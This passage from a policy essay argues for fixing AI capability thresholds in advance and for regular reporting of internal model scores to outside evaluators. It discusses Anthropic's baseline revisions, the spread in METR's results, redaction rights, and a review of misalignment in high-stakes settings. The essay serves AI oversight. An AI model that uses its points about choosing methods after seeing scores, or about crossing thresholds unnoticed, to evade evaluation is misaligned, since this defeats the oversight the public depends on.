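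### Fixing the test in advance

Anthropic's threshold shows why the details need to be settled early. Up to version 3.0 (February 2026), the company's policy indicated 2018–2024 as the baseline period. The company had replaced that baseline by April and added a second in July. Each change may have been an improvement, but when a company revises a threshold while its own measurements are close to it, outsiders can't easily tell whether the company is improving the threshold or trying to avoid crossing it.

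METR's results ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, so a company that chose its method after seeing the scores could reach almost any verdict. To prevent this, it would have to publish in advance its index, baseline period, treatment of uncertainty, test dates and planned response to each result. It would also need a substitute in case the benchmarks become too easy, which is a real possibility given the measurement problems Kinniment and colleagues describe. Bova and colleagues recommend building tests both near the current frontier and well beyond it, which limits how far AI can pass a threshold unnoticed.

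If a fixed test turns out to be badly designed, the company could revise it and publish the results of both the old and new versions for a year, so that the revision could not hide that the threshold had been crossed.

### Reporting internal models to outsiders

Outsiders would learn of an acceleration sooner if companies regularly gave an evaluator the scores of their best internal models and the dates on which staff began using them. One-off reviews are slow. METR's review of Anthropic's July models appeared 113 days after the date it covered, almost as long as the gap between Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview.

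The terms of access matter too. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, although it made no redactions. The reviewers expected different terms in future. In its November assessment, METR had the right to reveal that Anthropic had made redactions and to say whether they affected METR's findings.

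Companies have a legitimate reason to keep some details secret, but METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk despite Anthropic's redactions. A reporting rule could guarantee the evaluator the right to publish a probability that each threshold has been crossed, without the technical details. The public would still have to trust the evaluator, but would no longer depend on the company alone.

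Voluntary reports can also reveal more than outsiders expect. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he was sceptical of the reports at first but found a lot of new and sometimes alarming information in them that Anthropic did not have to disclose. But the August report is 186 pages long, and a few numbers published every month would be more useful to a reader looking for early warning of an acceleration.
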